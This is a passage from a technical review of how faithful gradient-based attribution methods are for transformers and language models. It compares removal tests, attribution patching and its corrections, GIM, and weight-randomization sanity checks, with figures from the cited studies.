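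A method can get the sign of the top item right and still rank the rest poorly. Liu and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the absolute scores and the effects of removal. In the simpler models, it was 0.54 for gradient times attention and 0.41 for attention. The order reversed in the transformers, where gradient times attention scored 0.13 and attention 0.36. The Chefer rule reached 0.43, so the last layer alone probably isn't enough to rank a transformer's inputs.

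The sign test also counts every violation equally, whether the probability moves by 0.001 or by 0.5. When removal has almost no effect, the sign of the change may be mostly noise.

In a further experiment on two review datasets, almost all methods had more violations when the model had more nonlinear layers. This is expected, because each nonlinear layer is another place where the gradient can change when an item is removed from the input.

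### Language models that generate text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, extended this kind of evaluation to the decoder-only transformers used in current chatbots. Their method, Grad-ELLM, is closely related to gradient times attention. In each layer, it takes the dot product of the gradient of the attention output with each weighted value vector and sets negative results to zero. It can also sum the results over several layers.

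Grad-ELLM differs mainly in its weights. It replaces the softmax with a rescaling that maps the lowest attention score in a row to 0 and the highest to 1. In the first Colosseum example, the scores for "The" and "Colosseum" were 1.79 and 2.48, and the other two were 0. The softmax gives "The" half the weight of "Colosseum", while the rescaling gives it 72% of that weight. Huang and Chan make this change to reveal tokens that resemble the attended one but receive little attention. The result no longer estimates what the head copied, because the model didn't use these weights.

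They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the deletion test, they removed tokens in order, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the answer flipped. In the insertion test, they restored tokens in order. The table shows the area under the curve, averaged over two sentiment datasets and one dataset of yes-or-no questions. A larger area is better for deletion, and a smaller area is better for insertion.

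| Scoring method | Deletion, Llama | Deletion, Mistral | Insertion, Llama | Insertion, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.224 |
| Attention weight, last layer | 0.276 | 0.302 | 0.152 | 0.143 |
| Gradient times input | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.144 | 0.142 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.150 | 0.162 |
| Grad-ELLM, rescaled weights | 0.269 | 0.271 | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| Grad-ELLM, softmax weights | 0.284 | 0.270 | 0.158 | 0.176 |

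Value Zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero, keeps the queries and keys fixed, and measures how much the resulting representation changes.

Of the methods in the table, Grad-ELLM with softmax weights is the closest to plain gradient times attention. It beats random scores in all four columns, but it beats attention only in the deletion test on Llama and loses to attention in the other three. This result is much weaker than Serrano and Smith's. One likely reason is that Serrano and Smith removed the same items they had scored, whereas Huang and Chan scored positions inside the model, where information from different tokens has already mixed, and then removed tokens from the prompt.

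The best method also depended on the task. On the yes-or-no questions, gradient times input scored 0.296 in the deletion test on Llama, well above attention's 0.239. On the two sentiment datasets, attention scored higher.

The gradient methods do run faster. For one movie review on Llama, Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds, integrated gradients 6.45 seconds, and Value Zeroing 45.2 seconds.

### How much each test removes

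Grad-ELLM does better on the measures that Huang and Chan prefer. These use the sizes of the scores and not only their order. For each token, a random draw decides whether to keep its embedding or replace it with zeros, and the score sets the probability. Let D be the distance between the model's original distribution over next tokens and its distribution after the change, and let D₀ be this distance when the whole input is zero. The two measures are

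sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

comprehensiveness = D_drop / D₀

D_keep comes from inputs that keep each token with a probability equal to its score, and D_drop from inputs that drop each token with that probability. Higher values are better for both.

These measures are flawed when the methods' scores differ in overall size, because keeping more text preserves more of the output even if the words are poorly chosen. On movie reviews with Llama, attention and the common gradient methods kept 17 to 21 words on average, Grad-ELLM kept 62, and random scores kept 80. Grad-ELLM and random scores had the highest sufficiency, 0.138 and 0.132, while no other method exceeded 0.091.

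Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. If three words have scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the test keeps 1.4 of them on average. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which lowers the average to 0.98. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve. The table averages five datasets.

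| Scoring method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 0.383 | 1.115 | 0.491 |
| Random | 0.379 | 0.333 | 1.078 | 0.548 |
| Gradient times input | 0.329 | 0.334 | 0.974 | 0.401 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.872 | 0.373 |
| Attention weight, last layer | 0.278 | 0.307 | 0.430 | 0.354 |
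| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.237 | 0.706 | 0.249 |

Grad-ELLM comes first in three of the four columns, but random scores come second in two columns and first in another. Random scores contain no information about the model, so a metric that ranks them above integrated gradients and attention is hard to accept as a measure of faithfulness. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads importance more evenly over its context, which would make random removal more disruptive. That doesn't explain why random scores do so well on Llama.

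How well Value Zeroing does depends heavily on the test. On Llama, it had the best deletion score of all the methods but the lowest sufficiency. Deletion uses only the order of a method's scores, while probabilistic measures such as sufficiency also depend on how the scores spread between 0 and 1. Raising the scores to a power gives the methods the same average score but not the same spread.

Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, using these same measures. This gives their method some advantage over methods without a similar setting to adjust.

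The rankings changed again with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Attention had the highest average sufficiency, 0.619, compared with 0.593 for Grad-ELLM and 0.510 for random scores, which came last. Grad-ELLM had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.420, compared with 0.416 for attention.

### Unnatural inputs

Replacing embeddings with zeros gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. In Huang and Chan's results for Llama on yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness was 2.46 for Grad-ELLM and 2.38 for random scores. A value above 1 means that dropping some tokens changed the output more than dropping all of them. Such a value can't represent the share of the evidence that the method found, and the model is probably reacting to the damaged text itself.

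This problem makes a disagreement between the gradient and the removal test ambiguous. The gradient may have failed to capture something important, or the removal may have affected the model in a way unrelated to its original prediction.

One remedy is to retrain the model on inputs with the top-ranked items masked and measure how much performance drops. Retraining gives the model experience with masked inputs, but the test then measures a different model, which may have learned to rely on the remaining evidence.

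Removing a token also changes where the model attends. To isolate this effect, Huang and Chan ran a further experiment in which they saved the attention weights from the original run and reused them after each removal, so that only the information at the removed positions could change. With Llama, average sufficiency rose for every method, including from 0.278 to 0.569 for attention. Much of the damage in the main test therefore came from changes in attention, not directly from the missing content.

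The rankings also changed, with random scores falling to last place in sufficiency on both models. Grad-ELLM lost its lead in sufficiency, scoring 0.566 on Llama compared with 0.582 for gradient times input and 0.569 for attention. This counts against Grad-ELLM because its formula also holds each head's attention weights fixed when it assigns credit. Grad-ELLM's rescaled weights may be part of the reason, since the model kept using its original softmax weights. On Mistral, though, Grad-ELLM had the highest comprehensiveness in this version of the test.

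### Redundant evidence

The results of removal tests also depend on how often the input repeats the same evidence. Serrano and Smith describe a question about sports in which several sentences each make the topic clear, so removing any one of them changes little. Removing items in sequence can detect such a group only if the ranking puts all its members near the top.

An encoder can create redundancy that the text itself doesn't have. In Serrano and Smith's recurrent models that attended directly to words, the decision often didn't change until most of the words had been removed, and a text could have hundreds. For some combinations of model and ranking, the median decision changed only after all or nearly all the items were removed. Decisions changed after far fewer removals with convolutional encoders, and after fewer still with no encoder. The recurrent encoder had apparently spread the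 evidence from a few words over many positions.

The number of removals therefore depends on the model's redundancy as well as the quality of the ranking. Researchers can use it to compare rankings within one model, but a lower count in one model than in another doesn't show that the first model's scores are more faithful.

Jain and Wallace found similar redundancy by shuffling attention weights. They assigned each text's weights to random positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small even when one of the original weights was large. For one negative movie review, the median was only 0.006. But shuffling considerably changed the predictions for medical notes that the model had classified as showing diabetes. Jain and Wallace think that a few specific words identify the disease, so the prediction fails when the model attends elsewhere.

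When redundant items saturate a later layer, as in the earlier example of two heads with a capped output, the gradient for each item and the effect of removing it alone are both near zero. In this case, their agreement is not evidence that the items are unimportant.

### Tests that do not use removal

Other tests avoid unnatural inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution maps could help a new model learn. They made the maps by scoring how much each source word contributed to each word of a trained teacher model's translation. They then trained a student model from scratch, combining these maps with the attention scores in the student's encoder. A map that captures how the teacher relates the source sentence to its translation should help the student translate.

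They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences it shares with a human reference. The table shows results for translation into English when they multiplied the student's attention scores by maps from the Marian-MT teacher.

| Attribution map | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
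| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the attribution maps from the reference translation and gave them to the student during testing as well as training, so each map leaked information about the correct answer, such as its length and which source word each part corresponds to. The large gains therefore don't mean that attribution maps nearly double the quality of translation, and the researchers use the scores only to compare maps.

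Even as a comparison, the test puts gradients at a disadvantage. Nourbakhsh and colleagues reduced each word's gradient vector to its length, which discards the sign. They also took most gradient maps from the first layer but averaged attention and Value Zeroing over layers. The choice of layer clearly matters, because gradient times activation, which is the same calculation as gradient times input but at a later layer, scored 3.4 to 4.5 points higher.

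How the map is inserted also matters. With a different teacher, mBART, attention maps for German raised BLEU by 12.9 points when multiplied into the student's scores but lowered it by 1.1 when added to them. Inserting maps into the layers that connect the translation to the source text rarely helped.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then trained another transformer to reproduce the maps and found that the maps it reproduced most accurately were also the most useful to the student. The test may therefore favor maps in a form that transformers can easily use, which would give attention maps an advantage. The test did not include the product of attention and its gradient, so it is at most indirect evidence about that method.

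For image models, researchers often check whether a map highlights the labeled object. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) used this kind of test to compare two ways of passing credit through the attention blocks of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. One held the attention weights constant and passed credit only through the value vectors. The other used the full gradient, which also includes the paths through the queries and keys. The value path alone scored 0.711 on localization, and the full gradient scored 0.624.

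This result gives some support for leaving out the query and key paths, as gradient times attention does within each head. But it may not carry over to ordinary gradients, because outside the attention blocks the method used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides credit in proportion to each input's contribution. The comparison also used settings chosen for good localization, which may have favored the value-only version.

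A faithful map can also score poorly on localization. If a classifier recognizes boats partly by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water, which lowers its score. Ali and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly in their text experiments and found that holding only the attention weights constant made little difference.

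## Interventions inside language models

Deleting a word from a prompt changes every layer of a model, so it is a rough test of a score for one internal connection. Activation patching is more precise because it replaces only one internal quantity. Researchers can compare the resulting change in the output with the change predicted from the gradient.

### Attribution patching

Nanda introduced attribution patching as a fast estimate of what activation patching would find. Let run A be the run that receives the replacement and run B the run that supplies it. For an internal quantity x, such as a head's output, the estimate uses the gradient from run A:

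estimated change in z = (x_B − x_A) · dz/dx

Suppose run A uses a prompt about the Colosseum and run B uses the same prompt about the Louvre. One head's attention weight on the landmark is 0.60 in run A and 0.10 in run B, and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that weight is 4 in run A. Attribution patching predicts that replacing run A's weight with run B's will change the logit difference by −0.50 × 4 = −2.0. If the weight is instead set to zero, the predicted change is −0.60 × 4 = −2.4, which is the negative of gradient times attention. Tests of attribution patching are therefore indirect evidence about gradient times attention, although setting a weight to zero is often a larger change than replacing it with its value from a similar prompt.

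The estimates for every component require one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on run A. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

Nanda compared the two methods in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The second prompt swaps the name of the giver. The estimates were good for small pieces of the model (head outputs, queries, keys, value vectors and attention weights) and for the outputs of most whole layers. They were bad for the residual stream and the first MLP.

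Normalization explains much of the trouble with the residual stream. Take a model that rescales a two-entry vector to length 1 and outputs the first entry. For the vector (3, 4), the output is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096). Changing the vector to (2.9, 4) lowers the output by 0.0130, and the gradient predicts 0.0128. Replacing the whole vector with (−4, 3) lowers the output by 1.4, but the gradient predicts only 0.8. A single head usually adds a small part of the residual stream, so patching one head is more like the first change. Nanda expected the gradient to estimate the effects of residual stream patches near the last layer almost perfectly, because little computation remains after that point, and was surprised that the final normalization made the estimates so inaccurate.

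In Nanda's view, the linear approximation fails for a different reason at the first MLP in GPT-2 Small. This layer seems to act as a second embedding that later layers use to identify the token. Tokens are discrete, so there's no reason to expect the points on a straight line between the vectors for "John" and "Mary" to be meaningful.

In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.006. They then kept the difference between the two runs but replaced the gradient with one that treats attention weights and normalization factors as constants and simplifies the MLPs' nonlinear steps. The correlation rose to 0.956 with no extra passes through the model. The improvement was larger for MLP outputs and the residual stream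 than for attention outputs.

The correlation of 0.006 looks much worse than Nanda's result for most MLPs in GPT-2 Small. The two results may be compatible, since this kind of correlation depends heavily on extreme values, and one badly estimated layer could lower it sharply. Either way, the modified gradient's success suggests that the ordinary gradient's errors came from the nonlinear steps that Jafari and colleagues replaced.

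Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made the comparison in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5 it was 0.089, which is not distinguishable from zero.

### Queries, keys and saturated attention

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, made the first systematic study of where attribution patching fails. They worked with the Pythia language models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and used the log probability of the correct token as the output. They patched single neurons in one set of experiments, and in another they patched each attention head's query, key, value and output separately at each position.

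The AtP* paper focuses mostly on false negatives, which are components with a large real effect but a small estimated one. A researcher can catch false positives by patching the highest-ranked components, which takes little compute if there are only a few hundred. Catching a false negative could require patching every component, and a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations.

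One pair of prompts asked Pythia-12B which country a city is in, with Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other. Attribution patching missed many important components, especially queries and keys. Many of the missed components changed some attention weight by a large amount when replaced, which suggests that the softmax caused the misses.

When only one key changes, only one score in each row changes. Let C be the sum of the exponentials of the other scores, which stay fixed. The attention weight is then

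s_j = exp(a_j) / (exp(a_j) + C) = sigmoid(a_j − log C)

This is the S-shaped curve from the earlier switch example. It is steepest at a weight of 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1.

Suppose a head gives 0.99 of its attention to one source, and patching that source's key lowers its score by 6. The weight falls to 0.20, a drop of 0.79. But at a weight of 0.99, the slope of the weight with respect to the score is only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.06. If this source has a weight gradient of 4 and all the others have gradients of zero, attribution patching estimates that z falls by 0.24, while using the true change in the weight gives an estimated fall of 3.2.

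The gradient also underestimates the patch's effect at the other end of the curve. If the head starts with a weight of 0.01 and the patch raises the score by 6, the weight rises to 0.80, but the gradient estimate is 0.07. The gradient overestimates the effect in the middle of the curve. If the weight starts at 0.5, the estimate for the same increase in score is 2, which is impossible because an attention weight can't exceed 1.

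Kramár and colleagues' repair is to compute this first step exactly. They combine the patched query or key with the other queries and keys from the original run, apply the softmax again, and take the difference between the new and old weights. They then multiply each difference by its weight gradient and add up the results:

estimated change in z = Σ_k (new s_k − old s_k) × g_k

For a key, they add this sum over all the positions that read from it. Doing this separately for every key would be slow, but the unpatched sources keep their relative shares, so the sum for one reading position simplifies. If Δs_j is the exact change in the weight on source j, and m is the attention-weighted average gradient from before, the estimate is

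Δs_j (g_j − m) / (1 − s_j)

Setting Δs_j to −s_j gives the earlier formula for blocking a connection before the softmax, except for the sign. With this shortcut, repairing all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

On the Barcelona prompt, the repair removed many of the false negatives. This is encouraging for gradient times attention, because the repaired estimate uses the same weight gradients. Those errors had come from using a gradient to predict how the attention weights would change, a step that gradient times attention doesn't need. Saturation can still affect gradient times attention, because the weight gradient passes through every later layer. The gradient can be close to zero if the connection affects the output by redirecting a later head whose own softmax is saturated.

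### Paths that cancel

Kramár and colleagues found a second kind of false negative, caused by cancellation rather than flat curves. A component can affect the output directly, by adding to the residual stream that the final layer reads, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. The gradient sums the two effects. If they have opposite signs and nearly the same size, a small error in one can bring the estimated total close to zero.

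For example, suppose a neuron directly raises z by 10 and indirectly lowers it by 9, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, so a 10% error in the indirect effect produces a 90% error in the total.

The proposed remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. A component's final score is the sum of the absolute values of the estimates from these passes, divided by the number of layers minus one. The subtraction accounts for the pass that blocks the component's own layer, which always gives an estimate of zero.

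Suppose the model in the example has five layers, the neuron is in the first, and its whole indirect effect goes through the fourth. Blocking the fourth layer leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate is 10. Blocking the first gives 0, and blocking each of the other three gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 0.3) / 4, or about 2.6. This overstates the real effect of 1, but it ranks the neuron high enough for a researcher to test it. GradDrop is a way to find candidates, but it uses absolute values, so its scores don't show whether a component helped or hurt the answer.

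To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B, compared with a median of 0.77 among all neurons with any direct effect. At a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect cancelled most of the direct effect, and an error of about 9% in the indirect effect would have been enough to bring the estimate to zero. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains this case too, it must have been between indirect paths, which this ratio can't detect.

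The weight gradient has the same weakness, because it also adds up every path from the head's output to z. A connection might copy a name that supports the answer, and a later head might suppress that name in response. The gradient measures only the net effect. If it is small, blocking the gradient through one later layer at a time is a simple way to check whether larger effects are canceling out.

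Cancellation tends to depend on the exact pair of prompts, so GradDrop is less useful when averaging over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend both GradDrop and the softmax repair for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

Even without corrections, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any alternative Kramár and colleagues tried, such as patching random groups of components and working out which members mattered. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated pieces of text than on carefully matched prompts. But they tested how well it ranks components, not how accurately it estimates the size of their effects, and they used one model family and few prompt pairs.

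Researchers who need more assurance can check for large effects that the ranking may have missed. They set aside the top-ranked components, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the results for subsets that include a given component with the results for those that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect remaining among the low-ranked components.

### Redundant sources in one head

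The repaired estimate still gives zero when several sources carry the same information. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. In their example, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three sources with values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output, z, is 1.

| Source | Weight | Value | Score gradient | z if only this source is blocked | Gradient times attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
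| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Blocking the first source before the softmax moves all the attention to the second, which has the same value, so z doesn't change. Blocking both moves the attention to the third source, and z falls to 0. The score gradients are zero because the value of each of the first two sources equals the attention-weighted average of the values the head reads. The gradients for the queries and keys pass through the scores, so they are zero too.

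The gradients with respect to the attention weights are 1, 1 and 0, so they don't all vanish, and gradient times attention gives each of the first two sources half of the output. This failure therefore affects only the gradients with respect to scores, queries and keys.

However, gradient times attention does not measure the joint effect in general. If all three values were lowered by 1, to 0, 0 and −1, every product would be zero, but blocking the first two sources together would still lower z by 1. The products match the joint effect in the original example only because the third source's value is zero.

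Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in real language models. They took the top 1% of attention weights by gradient times attention, kept the rows with at least two weights above 0.01, and counted a row as self-repair if the gradients with respect to those weights were nearly equal. Every input contained such cases, with averages from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds, which they used only to get a set of cases to plot.

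They then removed the two largest attention scores in each case, first one at a time and then together. In Llama-3.2-1B, on a fact-checking task, removing both consistently changed the output more than the sum of the two separate effects. Some gap was expected because they had selected cases with nearly equal gradients, but the experiment shows that the gap survives in a real model, where later layers could have hidden it.

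Their correction changes the softmax only in the backward pass. It divides the scores by a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even, and computes the gradient as if the head had used those weights. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the values are again 1, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 changes the weights to about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The score gradient for each of the first two sources rises from 0.005 to 0.015 because the third source now has more weight. In the tests on Llama, the higher temperature brought the estimates closer to the effect of removing both scores. Edin and colleagues found this method by trial, choosing what best matched joint removal, and selected the temperature using Gemma-2-2B on two datasets.

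### How much the correction helps

Their full method, GIM, combines the raised temperature with two gradient changes described earlier, treating normalization factors as constants and dividing the gradient by two at each multiplication. They tested it on a benchmark for finding circuits, the small sets of components and links that carry out a task. The benchmark keeps the links with the highest scores, replaces the rest with values from another prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains.

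GIM's average score was 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching of links and 0.27 for random scores. The best existing method that could be run on every task scored 1.56. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), that method replaces the single gradient with an average of gradients taken between the two inputs, as in integrated gradients.

A score above 1 means that the reduced model prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can therefore raise the score, even if the full model uses them. On a second measure, which gives better scores to reduced models that stay close to the full model, GIM did only about as well as the existing method. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage is in distinguishing positive effects from negative ones.

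GIM also beat actual patching of single links on two tasks with a small Qwen-2.5 model, scoring 2.02 against 1.21 and 2.47 against 0.85. On GPT-2, patching was slightly better, at 2.30 against 2.24. An estimate can beat the quantity it estimates here because the benchmark removes many links together, while patching tests them one at a time. Hao and colleagues found the same thing when they pruned heads.

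Edin and colleagues also used GIM to score the words of a prompt in seven language models on six datasets. GIM came first in most combinations of model and dataset, and AttnLRP was a close second where it was available. To see which of GIM's changes mattered, they removed each one in turn in five of the models. The table shows comprehensiveness, the damage from removing the top-ranked words, averaged over the six datasets. Higher is better.

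| Model | Full GIM | Without raised temperature | Without constant normalization | Without dividing by two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

The raised temperature, GIM's way of dealing with redundant attention, made little difference in most models. Dividing by two at multiplications mattered far more, and so did constant normalization in every model except Qwen-2.5-3B. GIM's good results are therefore weak evidence that self-repair is a major problem for gradients in practice.

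Qwen-2.5-1.5B is the exception to the claim that raising the temperature helps. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were each better without the change on five of the six datasets. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the raised temperature clearly improved sufficiency. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a deeper theory of why each change improves the scores. They also say the temperature correction naively assumes that a change to the input always affects all the redundant scores together.

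### Should a redundant connection count as important?

Edin and colleagues borrow an example from Judea Pearl, who studies causation. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping just one soldier would not have saved him, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither was responsible. Stopping both would have saved him, which shows that they were.

Whether the analogy fits depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to fix an error by blocking a single connection needs to know the effect of blocking it. If another source will replace it, the correct score is zero. The same score would mislead an auditor who wants to know what information a decision rested on, since both sources may have carried the decisive fact. Edin and colleagues similarly argue that the choice depends on the causal question, and that the joint effect is appropriate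 when a change would affect several of the scores at once.

The direction of patching also matters. Nanda describes an output that needs only one of two components, A or B. In a run where both are active, disabling either one has no effect, because neither is necessary. In a run where both are inactive, restoring either one brings back the full output, because each is sufficient. If the output needs both A and B, disabling one destroys the output, and restoring only one does nothing. Gradient times attention estimates the effect of removing attention from the run that produced the output, so it is closer to a test of what was necessary.

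Gradient times attention still gives credit to redundant sources within a head, as in the example with values of 1, 1 and 0, because it measures the effect of lowering one weight without raising the others. It gives no credit when the redundancy is between heads, as in the earlier case where two heads fed a capped output and both weight gradients were zero.

In GPT-2 Small, deleting one head that copies names makes other heads in later layers, called backup heads, copy them more strongly. Nanda suspects that training caused this. GPT-2 was probably trained with attention dropout, which randomly sets a tenth of the attention weights to zero, so relying on a single head for an important connection would have been risky. If it was trained this way, deleting one of its attention weights after the softmax is less unnatural than it first appears.

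A gradient may identify the main head here as important even when patching shows no effect. The backup depends on nonlinear changes in attention that cancel the damage from a full replacement but not from a tiny step. Nanda considers this an advantage because the head does normally perform the task. A gradient result that differs from activation patching therefore isn't always wrong about the original run.

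### Measuring the error

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors in attribution patching estimates for models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each task, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest patching effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of real effects. Plain attribution patching had average errors between 7% and 69%.

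They also tested a second-order correction. The gradient gives the slope of z at the starting point, and the correction adds half the curvature in the direction of the patch. Computing the correction takes one more backward pass. Splitting the patch into several steps and correcting each one is more accurate. The table gives the percentage error for some tasks. In the factual task the model recalls a fact, and in the greater-than task it completes a span of years with a later year.

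| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow | 30.6 |
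| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow | 71.4 |

On the IOI task in GPT-2 and Llama, the five-step correction removed more than four fifths of the error. On Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. Correction barely changed the errors on factual recall. This is strange because averaging the gradient along the path of a single component's patch should give the patch's exact effect with enough steps. Two ways of averaging left almost the same error in Pythia-410M, so curvature alone probably doesn't explain the remaining error. Either z changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or the estimates and the patching experiments differ in some other way.

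Such errors can cause a researcher to leave a head out of a circuit. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names in the IOI task ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have dropped it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. For neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. They conclude that repairs to the nearest nonlinear step, including the one by Kramár and colleagues, are incomplete.

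That conclusion is reasonable for neurons and head outputs, but Zhang and Wang did not test the softmax repair, which is meant for queries and keys. Queries and keys feed into a softmax that can saturate, so computing that step exactly can remove a large error. Head outputs and attention weights come after the softmax, so the errors that remain in gradient times attention are the downstream ones that Zhang and Wang describe.

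GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, which seems to contradict its benchmark results. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the difference between scoring whole components and scoring the links between them. Another reason is that GIM is designed to estimate joint effects, while Zhang and Wang's reference scores come from patching one component at a time. If sources are redundant, a method that estimates joint effects well should fail to match those scores.

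Researchers can also use the curvature to flag estimates that may be wrong, without correcting them. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. A ratio near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate completely. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. Correcting only the flagged components takes much less computation than correcting all of them.

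For a single attention weight that might be set to zero, the ratio is s|z″| / (2|g|), where z″ is the curvature. In the earlier switch example, at a weight of 0.9, gradient times attention was 0.006 although removal lowered z by 1. The ratio there is about 9, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. Adding the correction raises the estimate only to 0.06, because the slope and curvature are both small at that point. Where the curve is perfectly flat, as with the capped output of two redundant heads, both are zero, and only a larger intervention can reveal the effect.

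## Models altered to test or mislead gradients

The experiments so far change an input or an internal quantity, but not the model's weights. Researchers can also check a score by changing the weights. One way is to destroy what the model has learned, which should change any score that depends on that learning. Another is to alter the model without affecting its predictions and see whether a score that explains those predictions stays the same, as it should.

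### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until no learned weights remained. At each step they recomputed the attribution maps and compared them with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorize but not generalize from.

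Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each unit during the backward pass, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Ordinary gradients changed, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which weights the features of the last convolutional layer by their gradients.

With gradient times input, a bird's outline in one example was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the input is a fixed factor in the product, so its structure remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

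These tests covered input gradients and Grad-CAM, but the explanation also applies to gradient times attention, where the attention weight is the fixed factor. In the earlier movie review, the attention weights were 0.50 for "film", 0.29 for "superb", 0.20 for "dull" and 0.01 for "masterpiece". Randomizing only the later layers leaves these weights unchanged but changes the gradients, say to −0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and −1.2. The products are then −0.40, 0.26, 0.10 and −0.01. Their signs are meaningless, but their absolute values still rank the words in order of attention. A map of absolute values could therefore look stable even though its gradients contain no learned information.

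### Disputes about the test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to using this test to rank methods. Guided Backpropagation does badly on the test, but it clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers covered the image regions each method scored highly with blurred patches and measured the drop in the model's output.

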